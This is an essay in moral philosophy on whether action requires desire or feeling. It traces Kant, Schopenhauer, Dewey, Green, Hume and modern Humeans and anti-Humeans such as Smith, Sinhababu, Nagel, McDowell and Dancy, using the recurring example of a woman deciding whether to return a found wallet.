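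Kant's main complaint about compassion is that it interferes with judgement. In a passage that Schopenhauer quotes with disgust, Kant says that tender-hearted sympathy would trouble right-thinking people because it would confuse their considered maxims. Suppose the woman with the wallet has a brother who can't pay his rent, and the wallet belongs to the landlord who once evicted her. She may feel a great deal for her brother and nothing for the landlord, so genuine compassion may lead her to steal the money and give it to her brother. A later section covers experiments on how much sympathy favours some people over others.

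Schopenhauer answers this in his account of justice. Compassion in its lower degree keeps us from causing harm, and in its higher degree leads us to help. We do not have to feel it each time we act justly, and if we had to, it would often come too late. People of good character learn once and for all that injustice makes its victims suffer, adopt the rule of harming no one, and keep to it by resolve. Schopenhauer compares such principles to a reservoir, which holds water for when the spring that feeds it is not flowing. A woman who has adopted the rule will return the landlord's wallet without feeling sorry for him.

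This is sensible, but it brings Schopenhauer much closer to Kant. On the day, the woman acts on a general principle despite a strong present feeling, and he had said that abstract principles are useless against such feelings. He can reply that the principle gets its strength from compassion she felt in the past. But she has never felt any for the landlord. To apply the rule to him, she must accept that his loss matters as much as anyone else's, and she did not learn that from her compassion, which is much stronger for some people than for others.

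### Dewey's question about respect

Half a century later, Dewey defended ordinary feeling without giving compassion any special place. Kant tries to escape the dilemma by claiming that respect is a rational feeling. Dewey leaves aside whether the bare idea of law could arouse any feeling and argues that, even if it could, the claim is fatal to Kant's position. If feeling is unfit to be a moral motive because it is sensuous, respect is unfit too, and if respect can be an exception, Kant must explain why patriotism, friendship, philanthropy and love can't be. Dewey even adds curiosity, indignation and the desire for approval to the list. He calls Kant's separation of respect from all other feelings "wholly arbitrary".

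Kantians reply that respect differs from other feelings in its origin, since for Kant it is an effect of being conscious of the law. So Kant has a reason for making respect an exception.

But the criterion may admit more feelings than Kant wants. People feel indignant at a swindle because they think the swindler has wronged someone. A patriot is attached to the idea of a country, most of whose inhabitants he will never meet. In both cases a thought produces the feeling, as it does with respect. Kant must therefore add that the thought has to be of the law itself, not of some object the person cares about. He supports this by claiming that any rule based on a desired object depends on pleasure and pain. The exception for respect therefore depends on his view of what it is to desire an object.

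Dewey has two further objections to Kant's account of respect. The first is that love, hatred and regard for others must have moved people for centuries before anyone was capable of a feeling as abstract as reverence for law. Kant could accept this and say that people in those centuries often did right without earning moral credit, or that they had an obscure grasp of the law all along. Second, Dewey suspects that reverence is a stage on the way to a higher moral feeling, love, which unites a person's own interest with the end they serve. Kant agreed that a being who did its duty gladly would have gone beyond respect, but he thought human beings could only strive towards that condition.

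Dewey drew these arguments partly from the Scottish philosopher Edward Caird. He refers readers to Caird's *The Critical Philosophy of Kant* (1889) for a longer version of them, and in his preface he calls his debt to that book "fundamental". He also cites Caird, along with "Duty for Duty's Sake", an essay in F. H. Bradley's *Ethical Studies* (1876), for the related charge that we cannot work out what to do from the mere form of law. Bradley had argued that to will is to will something in particular, and that a will with only the form of law before it would therefore have nothing to do.

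Dewey illustrates the charge with an intelligent adult who knows no moral code, only that he should act from respect for universal law. Such a man would have no idea which ends to pursue. A Kantian will say that ordinary life suggests the ends and the law only tests them. Dewey answers that universal stealing is no more self-contradictory than universal honesty, unless we already assume a social order that stealing would destroy. If he is right, the thought of law has an additional difficulty as a motive, because even someone moved by it would not know what to do.

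### The error Kant shares with the hedonists

Dewey traces Kant's distrust of feeling to a belief Kant shared with the hedonists, that all desire is for pleasure. This belief led Kant to place the good outside desire altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy* recounts that Bradley had also attacked hedonism in *Ethical Studies*, including the claim that people always seek pleasure. Dewey himself holds that people desire objects, which they think of as satisfying or developing themselves, and that pleasure comes with getting those objects.

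"Satisfying themselves" may sound like self-interest again. Dewey answers with an argument from the English writer Leslie Stephen. If your pain is painful to me only because it makes you less useful, I object to one of its effects and not to the pain itself. But if I do object to the pain itself, my satisfaction at your recovery is a sign that I am unselfish, because a selfish man would not have been satisfied by it. Dewey can therefore explain how another person's good moves us without supposing, as Schopenhauer did, that the barrier between two people has partly dissolved.

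Dewey holds that benevolence, as a mere feeling, has no more moral value than malevolence. Benevolence acquires value when the agent directs it to an end, and that end determines whether it is moral or immoral. He borrows an example from Jeremy Bentham, in which curiosity leads a boy to spin a top, read a useful book or let a wild ox loose in the road. People would call the first act indifferent, the second good and the third abominable, though curiosity motivates all three.

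Schopenhauer thinks compassion is what gives an act its worth, so he and Dewey disagree considerably. Dewey considers a man who gives money unwisely to a beggar because he feels benevolent. Dewey calls this immoral because the man has relieved his own feelings without asking what would help. He adds that it is better to secure people's freedom to manage without charity than to keep them dependent on it, and that some self-sacrifice is really an attempt to regulate other people's lives. Dewey accepts the Kantian point that sympathy can go wrong, but he blames the agent's aim rather than the sympathy itself.

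Dewey's view is close to Kant's incorporation thesis, the claim that a feeling leads a free person to act only when she has made it part of her maxim, the rule she acts on. Both philosophers think the moral significance of a feeling depends on what the agent does with it. But Kant assesses the maxim and treats her sympathy as harmless at best, while Dewey thinks a feeling becomes part of the moral motive when the agent has shaped it by a good end. For Dewey, then, the sympathetic finder needs no separate feeling of respect, as long as she is concerned about the owner's loss and isn't just trying to relieve her own unease.

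### The law of the desires

A defender of feeling still has to say what should happen when desires conflict. Dewey agrees with Kant that no desire can be left to govern itself and that only a desire controlled by the idea of law can be a moral motive, but he denies that the law comes from outside the desires. For him, the good is the "satisfaction of desires according to law", and the law is whatever adjustment among a person's desires allows the whole person to act.

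For Dewey, each desire starts out directed at its own satisfaction. Duty first limits the desire, then changes it to fit with the person's other activities. The woman who finds the wallet would like the cash, but she also wants to earn her living and for her and her neighbours to be able to trust one another. If she gives up the cash grudgingly, she has limited the desire but not yet changed it, and her will remains divided. When the change is complete, she wants to return the wallet. Dewey therefore takes "duty for duty's sake" to mean doing the required act for its own sake, and he thinks it a mistake to do it for the sake of some further thing called duty.

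The standard is social as well as personal. Dewey says that a person's individuality consists of her capacities and the surroundings in which she uses them, and he calls the active relation between the two her function. A citizen, for example, meets the needs of her city as well as cultivating patriotic sentiments.

The obvious objection to Dewey is that a person's desires may fit together well around something wicked. A slaveholder's tastes, family life and standing in the town may all support one another, and his neighbours may need him to go on as he is. Dewey can reply that the slaveholder's full surroundings are a community of persons that includes the slaves. This reply is right, but it relies on a principle about whose needs count that the slaveholder's desires don't contain. Dewey finds a similar principle in Kant's own idea of a kingdom of ends, a community in which everyone treats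 everyone else as an end, and he praises it as a truly social criterion.

### Whether Dewey reads Kant fairly

On pleasure, Dewey takes Kant at his word. Scholars dispute how far Kant's hedonism about desire extends, but Dewey did not invent it.

He is less fair in treating it as Kant's whole case against feeling, because Kant also objects that feelings depend on how a person happens to be made. Dewey can partly answer this objection, because a desire that someone has reshaped by reflecting on a common end is no longer a mere accident of temperament. But some people may never manage this, and Kant can explain more easily than Dewey why they still owe the landlord his money.

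Dewey writes that, for Kant, satisfying any desire is opposed to acting from duty, so morality must either leave the appetites untouched or abolish them. This is unfair to Kant, who allows people to satisfy appetites such as hunger and pursue their own happiness within the limits of the moral law. Dewey himself had said a page or two earlier that Kant suppresses desire only as a motive of action. The misreading doesn't undermine Dewey's dilemma, which requires only this narrower claim.

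### Green's unreachable ideal

Dewey soon made the same kind of criticism of an ally, the Oxford philosopher T. H. Green, whose *Prolegomena to Ethics* Dewey had listed among his main sources in 1891. Green had also rejected Kant's division between reason and desire, but in *Green's Theory of the Moral Motive*, Dewey (1892) argued that Green had brought it back in another form.

Green starts from the difference between an animal and a person. Hunger simply drives an animal to eat. A person notices that she is hungry and thinks of eating as a state in which she will find satisfaction. In noticing the want, she distinguishes herself from it, and so she realises that no single satisfaction would satisfy her as a whole. She therefore forms the idea of complete satisfaction, which she can never reach, and this idea is Green's moral ideal.

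Dewey thinks this leaves us worse off than Kant did. A purely moral act is very unlikely but conceivable on Kant's theory, whereas on Green's it is impossible, because every act satisfies some particular want and therefore falls short of the ideal. The ideal also cannot help anyone choose. Returning the wallet and keeping it would both leave the woman incompletely satisfied, so both fall short of the ideal in the same way.

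Dewey wants moral theory to be a tool that people can use to understand the case in front of them, not a rule book. He compares it to the geology and mechanics used by the engineers who had recently tunnelled under the St Clair River. These sciences contained no instructions for the tunnel, but the engineers relied on them to find out what the ground was like and what it required.

Green tried to make the ideal definite by arguing that it had taken shape in institutions and recognised duties, and that loyalty to these would keep people on the path of progress. Dewey agrees that institutions give guidance, but he denies that Green's theory can explain why we should follow that guidance, because if every particular act falls short of the ideal simply by being particular, so does every particular institution.

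An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Nicholas Rescher the view that unachievable ideals lead people to try harder and achieve more than they otherwise would. A violinist who will never play perfectly can still tell which of two performances came closer. This answers Dewey's complaint that Green's ideal is out of reach, but not the complaint that it is empty, because the violinist has a fairly detailed idea of what good playing sounds like.

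### Interest as a relation to an activity

Dewey increasingly based his positive theory on interest, which he had already distinguished from desire in the *Outlines*. Desire is for something a person lacks, whereas interest is satisfaction in an object she has at least partly made her own. Someone studying geometry may desire the knowledge she doesn't have and be interested in what she has begun to understand. This distinction fits awkwardly with his statement of the dilemma, where the end moves the agent by making her feel that her present state is worse.

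In the *Syllabus* he printed for his students in 1894, Dewey lists what an act must involve to count as the agent's own conduct. The agent must know what he is doing, but "a reasoning automaton" might know that too, so the act must also appeal to him and have value for him. Both his insight and his interest must express a settled disposition.

Dewey concludes that a person is only imperfectly moral as long as he needs fixed rules, and that he needs none once he understands what the situation demands and takes an interest in it. A football referee whose daughter is playing may doubt this, since he understands the game and cares about it but still does well to hold on to the rule. Dewey would allow him a principle, by which he means a method of dealing with cases, whereas a rule prescribes what to do in them. But the referee needs his principle to be firm when his interest pulls the other way.

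Dewey applied the theory to schools in "Interest in Relation to Training of the Will" (1896). Some educators wanted to make lessons attractive, while others wanted children to learn to work at things they disliked. Dewey thought both sides assumed that the lesson lay outside the child, so the teacher had to either offer a lure or demand an effort of will. In his view, genuine interest arises when a child identifies with an object through what he or she is doing. A boy building a boat, for example, already cares about measuring the planks.

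This changes the dilemma Dewey had put to Kant five years earlier. He had pictured a gap between the mind and the bare idea of an end, which feeling was needed to close. If the boat-builder is typical, that gap exists only for ends that a person has not yet connected with anything she does. A woman who has always dealt honestly with her neighbours needs no additional feeling to move her to return a wallet, because honesty is already part of how she lives. Kant might welcome this as a description of a good will. Dewey would still object that she cares about dealing honestly with particular people, and that nobody's life consists of caring about the form of law.

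## The Humean view: action needs desire, but the desire need not be felt

A woman who has always been honest may feel nothing in particular when she returns a lost wallet. Humeans hold that she still wanted to return it, and that she would not have done so without this desire. David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he means desires as well as emotions.

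### Hume's two arguments

Hume argues that reason directs the impulse to act but does not produce it. He considers two kinds of reasoning. The first concerns relations among ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The second concerns causes and effects. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we become attracted or averse to it, and the attraction or aversion extends to whatever we learn would cause it. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, it would not matter to us that one produces the other.

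The woman on the park bench uses a card in the wallet to work out where the owner lives and which bus goes there. A burglar could use the same information to plan a break-in. What the woman does with it depends on what she wants.

Hume draws his second conclusion from the first. Only an opposite impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason supplies none. If the cash tempts the woman and she returns it anyway, some other passion has stopped her from keeping it. This is why Hume writes, in his best-known sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

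A Kantian will object that Hume has considered only two kinds of reasoning and left out reasoning about what one ought to do. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume answers that moral judgements influence our conduct, that reason alone cannot do this, and that moral judgements therefore do not come from reason. But the second premise is the claim the Kantian disputes.

Hume's other argument starts from the claim that a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth, so no passion can be contrary to reason. We call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or when it leads him to choose means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief.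 Hume writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight unease.

This argument is less convincing than the first. People are usually angry at somebody about something, and the woman's desire plainly has an object too, the return of the wallet to its owner. Even Michael Smith, the leading Humean of recent decades, thinks Hume went too far. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith (1988) imagines a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy it. His beliefs may all be true and well founded, but his reasoning has gone wrong. Smith concludes that there are standards of reason for desires as well as for beliefs. Humeans can accept this standard, however, because it depends on the man's existing desire for a Picasso. It would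 not apply to a finder who did not care what happened to the wallet.

### Desires that we know by their effects

Hume thinks that when people seem to act on reason against desire, as they often do, they are mistaking a desire for reasoning. A man might stay at his desk while his friends go to the tavern, without being aware of longing for anything. The mistake arises because reasoning normally involves no noticeable emotion, and neither do certain desires. Hume calls these desires calm passions and says that they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". His examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he says that even love and grief may soften until they become "in a manner, imperceptible".

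A calm passion can still be a strong motive. Hume describes strength of mind as the tendency of a person's calm passions to prevail over her violent ones, so a desire can move someone strongly without being strongly felt. Dewey's second premise treats the two as the same. If we know of a desire mainly from what it leads a person to do, she may need the desire in order to act without needing to feel it much, or perhaps at all. Hume doesn't go quite as far as "at all", since he writes that calm passions produce little emotion and hedges with "in a manner".

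Hume can also use calm passions to explain what Kant calls acting from duty. Suppose the wallet belongs to the landlord who once evicted the woman, and she returns it coolly and without sympathy. Kant would say that reason moved her, while Hume would say that a settled desire to deal justly moved her and that she mistook it for reason because it was calm. We would expect her to be cool on either account, so we cannot use her report of how it felt to decide between them.

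Hume does not accept premise 3, the claim that every feeling that moves us is at bottom a desire for pleasure, even though his first argument starts from the prospect of pleasure and pain. When someone injures him, he says, resentment makes him want that person punished "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". His first argument works as long as the agent cares about something, whether or not it is her own pleasure.

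### Smith's argument from goals

Law reports in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith calls the Humean view a "dogma". Smith nevertheless argued for it, most influentially in his 1987 *Mind* article, *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. The article is about motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acts. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith points out that a cat meowing at the door in the morning has a motivating reason, since it is hungry and wants food. For Smith, such a reason consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that a certain act would bring it about.

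Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, a critique of Smith, sets out his argument in three steps:

- To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
- To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
- To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

Together, the three steps imply that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. Bromwich presents the third step as the conclusion, but it does not follow from the other two, and it most needs defending.

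Smith credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Mark Platts with the idea that mental states have a "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a mismatch gives us grounds for changing the belief, whereas a mismatch between the world and a goal gives us grounds for changing the world. Smith also distinguishes belief from desire causally. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring it about.

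The woman sees the wallet on the bench. If she had believed that its owner had it with him, she would now stop believing it, but she still wants him to have it. We can explain why she goes to his house by citing this desire and her belief about where he lives, without mentioning any feeling.

Smith thinks of a desire as a disposition of this sort, not as a feeling, for two main reasons. First, people can want something while feeling nothing about it. A mother filling in a tax form wants her children to be safe, though she may feel nothing about it until she hears a crash upstairs. Second, people can be wrong about what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a certain shop because it has a mirror, but never realizes that this is his reason. He might find out only when the shop takes the mirror down and he stops going. He could easily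 overlook a tendency in himself, though it would be odd to miss a feeling strong enough to keep him going to the same shop.

One could reply that the vain man enjoys each glimpse of himself but doesn't notice the enjoyment. His desire would then be felt but unnoticed. The example refutes the view that we always know our desires by introspection, but it does not prove that some desires involve no feeling.

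The disposition also explains how the woman adjusts to obstacles. Even if she is planning dinner as she walks to the owner's house, she will take another road if hers is closed, and put the wallet through the letter box if nobody answers the door. Someone walking that way merely out of habit would not do this. Smith also doesn't have to take her word for what her goal is. She may believe that she wants the owner to have his money when she actually wants his thanks. The letter box would be a good test, because she would get no thanks for returning the wallet anonymously.

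Smith's causal account of direction of fit is too simple as it stands. We go on believing that a stick half under water is straight even though it looks bent, and many desires fade once we see that we can't satisfy them. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) starts from a standard objection to Smith's analysis and proposes to explain the difference between beliefs and desires in terms of norms about what each ought to fit. Smith's wording in 1988 was already close to this, since he described a mismatch as "ground for" changing one thing or the other.

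But the change creates a gap in the argument. A belief might move a person to act even though they ought to revise it when the evidence goes against it. To exclude this, Smith needs the claim that no state has both features.

### Sinhababu's stronger theory

A reply in *Mind* the same year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), credited Smith with clarifying the debate but denied that he had identified its central issue or settled it. Smith's argument leaves open where desires come from. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, points out that in Smith's later theory, someone who comes to believe she would want something if she were fully rational can acquire the desire because of that belief. Sinhababu thinks this abandons the core of Hume's view, since reason is hardly a slave if it can "raise an army of new desires".

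In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) claims that action requires a desire, and that it requires no mental state besides a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He leaves open whether even the belief is necessary when someone simply wants to move her hand. He also claims that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire.

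The case of the landlord's wallet shows how the two views differ. The woman recognises his name and reasons that keeping his money would be stealing. Smith can allow that this conclusion gives her a wholly new desire to return the wallet. Sinhababu holds that it will do so only if she already has a relevant desire, such as a desire not to steal. On his view, a finder without such a desire could follow and accept every step of the reasoning and still keep the money.

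Sinhababu also describes desire in more detail than Smith does. On his account, a desire motivates action, but it also produces pleasure when its object seems more likely or is vividly sensed or imagined, and displeasure when the prospects get worse. The amount is roughly proportional to the desire's strength. Desire also directs attention. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table under it. Similarly, a finder who wants to help will probably look for an address, while a greedy one counts the notes.

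Vivid images strengthen a desire, and Sinhababu illustrates this with a story from Hume. The Athenian leader Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks, which would have made Athens supreme at sea. He explained it only to Aristides, whom the citizens trusted, and Aristides told them that it was very advantageous but very unjust. They voted unanimously against it. Hume did not take the vote as proof of their great love of justice, because "advantage" is a general word that gives people little to picture. They might have voted differently if someone had described the burning ships.

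Sinhababu distinguishes two kinds of desire, which he calls flavours. A positive desire, such as the desire for a good meal, brings delight when we expect to satisfy it and disappointment when we don't. An aversion, such as not wanting to miss a flight, brings relief or anxiety instead. This distinction helps answer an old complaint that Humeans cannot explain how it feels to act from obligation. If the woman is averse to wronging people, she may be uneasy while the landlord's wallet is in her bag and relieved when it is gone, without ever looking forward to the errand. She might say that she didn't want to go but had to, which is compatible with the theory because "want" in everyday speech often covers only positive desires.

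On this account, desire is essentially connected with motivation and pleasure, but its other features are contingent. Sinhababu thus restores some of the feeling that Smith leaves out, though less than Dewey requires. The woman planning dinner does not vividly picture the owner's relief, and his chances of recovering the wallet are not changing, so Sinhababu can allow that she feels nothing about it. If she dropped the wallet down a drain, Sinhababu would expect her to feel dismay.

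His case for the theory rests on its simplicity. If desires and beliefs can explain everything people do, we need not suppose that some beliefs also motivate us on their own. *Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) adds an argument from evolution. Other primates sometimes act altruistically, and since humans share ancestors with them, we should prefer an account of moral motivation that shows how ours could have developed from theirs. According to the paper, an account based on desires for particular ends and beliefs about how to achieve them does this best.

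These considerations create a presumption in favour of the Humean theory, but not a strong one. Humans can do algebra although the animals with which they share ancestors cannot, so common ancestry does not show that humans are motivated only in the ways other animals are. Simplicity favours a theory only if it explains the facts as well as its rivals do, and opponents question whether the Humean theory does.

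### Whether "desire" now means too little

According to PhilPapers, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. In this sense, premise 1 is true by definition, because "no one acts without a desire" means only that no one acts without a mental state that moves her to act. Kant could agree and add that the thought of duty is such a state.

Critics of the Humean theory, among them G. F. Schueler and Stephen Darwall, suspect that it gets its plausibility from this ambiguity. The theory is true but trivial in the thin sense of "desire", while in the ordinary sense it is interesting but seems to have counterexamples, since people go to meetings they have no desire to attend. A Humean who switches between the two senses can make the interesting claim look as well supported as the trivial one.

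Smith can answer that he claims more than that action requires a motivating state. He also claims that no belief is such a state, and that a person could have any given belief without the desire that accompanies it in someone else. Two people may agree about every detail of the wallet case, including that the wallet ought to be returned, and yet only one of them may return it. If Smith is right, they must differ psychologically in some further way. Rationalists often deny this and say that the person who doesn't return it has simply failed to respond to what she believes. A definition of "desire" can't settle this disagreement.

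Sinhababu replies by giving "desire" a richer meaning that includes pleasure, displeasure and attention. His theory would face a serious problem if people regularly acted to bring about an outcome without taking pleasure in its becoming likelier, feeling displeasure at a setback, or keeping their attention on it. He presents the theory as a truth about human beings, not a truth by definition, and thinks that creatures with a different psychology are possible.

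This is the better answer, because it exposes the theory to evidence. But it works only if Humeans don't posit an unnoticed desire, with effects too faint to detect, whenever someone acts without any sign of pleasure or displeasure. Hume's calm passions make that easy to do. If Humeans always do it, their theory is again compatible with anything, and they have returned to the thin sense of "desire" without admitting it. They have good reason to cite an unfelt desire when it also explains something besides the action, such as the detour around the closed road or the dismay at the drain.

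### Could one state be both belief and desire?

Smith's argument also fails if a single state can both represent the world and move us to change it. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". The woman's conviction that it is right to return the wallet might be one. It would be true or false depending on the facts, like a belief, and would motivate her to go to the owner's house, like a desire.

Smith calls the idea incoherent because a single state would have to tend both to disappear and to persist. When a person perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist. But Bromwich points out that this is a contradiction only if the belief and the desire have the same content, and here they can differ. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false.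 While she holds it, the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. In the same way, the woman would stop believing that she ought to return the wallet if she learned that its owner had thrown it away, but until then the belief would dispose her to return it.

That reply shows that besires are coherent, and Smith falls back on a claim about experience. He says that people with depression can lose all motivation without changing their view of what is good and right. If the judgement and the motive were one state, the motive could not disappear while the judgement remained. Bromwich answers that Smith merely asserts that the judgement remains. She cites studies in which people with depression think irrationally and view themselves and their future with unjustified negativity, so their moral judgement may suffer too.

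Smith has the stronger argument in this exchange, though he hasn't proved his case. A man who is unfairly gloomy about his prospects can still understand what he owes his children. People with depression often condemn themselves for failing to act, and it is hard to describe this without supposing that they still think they should. A later section covers the clinical and laboratory evidence.

Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs, moral or not, dispose us to act. She describes Margot, who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is an endangered marine species. When a colleague asks if she knew that it is endangered, Margot shakes her head and says she had no idea that any marine turtles were dying out. When she reads in a reputable article that the flatback is not endangered, she is not surprised. She has no wish to deceive anybody. We would doubt that she believes the flatback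 is endangered. Bromwich concludes that to believe something is in part to be disposed to act and think as if it were true.

Humeans can accept all of that. What counts as acting as if something were true depends on what the person wants. An honest finder who believes the wallet belongs to the landlord takes it to his office. A thief who believes the same thing hides it when the landlord walks by. Both act as if the wallet were the landlord's, and the belief doesn't determine whether someone returns the wallet or hides it. Bromwich's example also depends on what Margot wants, since we expect her to nod only because we assume she isn't trying to mislead her colleague.

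Moral beliefs are harder to treat this way, because it is less clear how someone could keep the wallet while acting as if returning it were right. A hypocrite might do so by praising honesty to his friends. Defenders of besires will say that he doesn't fully believe what he says, while Humeans will say that he believes it but doesn't care. The defenders sometimes add that only a besire could explain why a virtuous person is so reliably moved by her moral judgements. Smith answers that she is reliably moved because being virtuous includes having good desires.

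### The dilemma without felt desire

If the Humeans are right, premise 2 should not include the word "felt", because a desire moves the agent in every action but she may not feel it. Premise 3 is about feelings, so it would no longer cover everything that moves people to act. To restore his argument, Dewey would have to replace premise 3 with the claim that every desire, felt or unfelt, is for pleasure.

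The Humean theory does not support that claim. For Smith, the woman desires what she is disposed to bring about, and she is disposed to return the wallet to its owner. Sinhababu ties desire more closely to pleasure, but he too rejects the idea that we desire only pleasure. Acting on a desire therefore need not mean seeking one's own satisfaction, and it does not follow that no action is moral.

The Humean view is still open to Kant's complaint that inclination leads people to do right only by luck. If the woman had lacked the desire to return the wallet, Hume would not even call her unreasonable.

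How much of the Humean theory Kant could accept depends on the version. Smith thinks rationalists should agree that no belief is a motive, because they can still hold that in a rational person certain beliefs produce the desires that are motives. A Kantian could then say that recognising the moral law produces the desire to obey it. Sinhababu's second claim rules this out, because the desire would come from reasoning with no desire among its premises.

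## The view that reason or belief can move us without a prior desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that recognising a reason can give a person a new desire that does not depend on an earlier one. He agreed with Humeans that whenever someone acts intentionally, it is true to say that she wants to achieve her aim, but he denied that this shows what moved her.

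### Desires that result from reasons

Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires from motivated ones. Hunger is unmotivated because, although it has causes, nobody becomes hungry for a reason. A person has a motivated desire because of a reason he has recognised. For example, a hungry man who finds his refrigerator empty comes to want to go shopping. This desire depends on his hunger, and Nagel asks whether every motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one.

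The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who took up Nagel's argument, considers a man who shops today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He need not be hungry now. He does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but for Nagel this follows simply from his going to the shop for that purpose, so mentioning the desire redescribes what he is doing without identifying a further cause. Nagel calls the desire "only a logically necessary condition" of the man being moved to act.

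If this is right, the presence of a desire can't show whether Nagel or Hume is correct, because both expect to find one in every action. They disagree about where the explanation begins. Nagel thinks it can begin with the man seeing that he will need food, while Hume thinks it begins with the man already caring about his future comfort.

Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that something can follow logically from a description and still be a cause. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but his parents also caused him to exist. In the same way, even if acting on a belief about means implies wanting the end, that desire may help cause the action. Pigden is right, so Nagel's argument shows only that Humeans cannot prove their view by pointing out that people who act always want something. It doesn't show that a belief ever moves us without a desire's help.

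Pigden thinks a real desire for an end disposes a person to take other means to it as well. The man who wants to avoid hunger tomorrow would also accept an invitation to dinner. But he would accept it too if he was moved by seeing that he will need food, rather than by a desire, so his behaviour fits both explanations.

Pigden also points out that Nagel needs to show more than that belief alone can move us. Nagel wants to show that altruism is rationally required, so that a callous person is making a mistake. If nobody can be moved to relieve another's pain without already caring about it, a man who doesn't care may be hard-hearted without being irrational.

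*Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) describes a less radical way to resist Hume, which Nagel outlined but did not adopt. On this view, every action involves a desire, but desires are not simply given before reasoning starts and are themselves open to rational criticism. This rejects only the stronger reading of premise 1, on which the desire must already have been there, so Dewey's dilemma still stands.

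### What the virtuous person sees

John McDowell used Nagel's argument against Foot, who in the 1970s held that moral requirements give reasons only to people with suitable desires. In a 1978 paper that Pigden quotes, McDowell says that a person's view of the facts may be enough to show why an action appealed to them. We also credit the person with a desire, he says, but it is not "an independent extra component" of their reason.

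McDowell says that a virtuous person, such as a kind woman, has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. Suppose she misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. An unkind guest may also know about the trouble, but McDowell denies that the two see the situation in the same way and differ only in what they want. He thinks the friend's trouble stands out to the kind woman as the fact that matters, and that nobody could fully share her view of the situation without seeing a reason to comfort the friend.

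He adds that such a person does not always weigh moral reasons against others. Someone who is merely self-controlled may stand firm in danger because her reasons to stay outweigh her reasons to run. For the truly courageous person, the danger in that situation is no reason to run at all. McDowell calls this silencing. On his account, if the woman with the wallet is fully honest, she doesn't see the cash as a reason to keep it.

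In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) answers that kindness affects attention and feeling just as other desires do. A kind person notices a pedestrian's broken leg as a hungry person notices strawberries, and she gets impatient if her phone is slow to start when she wants to call an ambulance. Sinhababu therefore sees no need for a special moral perception. He says silencing happens because people don't weigh what they know they won't get.

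The parallels are good evidence that kindness usually involves desire, but McDowell could accept that and say the kind person wants to help because of how she sees the pedestrian. Sinhababu's better argument is again that his theory is simpler, since McDowell needs desire to explain hunger and something else to explain kindness. Whether that additional explanation is worth having depends partly on which creatures one is willing to call virtuous. McDowell says we call a lioness defending her cubs courageous only by courtesy, because she doesn't understand why she should defend them. Sinhababu concludes that animals can be virtuous, because they can have the right desires.

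Many readers have found silencing psychologically unrealistic. Vigani, in *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing*, replies that it happens less often than critics suppose, so virtuous people need not be detached or unfeeling, and she explains their way of seeing by how each person construes a situation. Bakhurst, in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022), defends McDowell against the Kantian charge that his moral reasons are incomplete without the backing of pure practical reason. One can also reject the Humean theory without accepting silencing. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, argues that recognising moral reasons moves us, but allows that such a reason may be only one consideration among several.

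### Desire as being moved, and desire as attention

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Nagel or McDowell, who both allow that some desires contribute independently to motivation. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he holds that only beliefs motivate. A person has one belief about how things are and another about how they would be if she acted, and the difference between them moves her. In *Practical Reality* (2000), he says that wanting to do something is just being motivated to do it. A person's beliefs explain why she is motivated, and her desire cannot, because it is the motivation being explained.

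Dewey's account of desire also starts from a contrast between the present state and a better one. He thought the agent had to feel the contrast as a lack, while Dancy thinks she only has to believe in it. But people believe in many such contrasts without being moved by them. The woman with the wallet knows that her neighbour's fence would look better painted, and she doesn't paint it. Dancy must say that she sees nothing in this that favours her painting it, whereas a Humean will say she doesn't care about fences. Pigden complains that Dancy gives no direct argument for choosing the first description, and relies on Nagel's passage to show that it is possible.

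In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that a person desires something, in one central sense, when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Someone who wants a new computer finds himself reading advertisements and dwelling on the features of each model. He may also judge that he has no good reason to buy one. His desire consists in the fact that these features keep seeming to him like reasons, even though he doesn't accept them as reasons on reflection.

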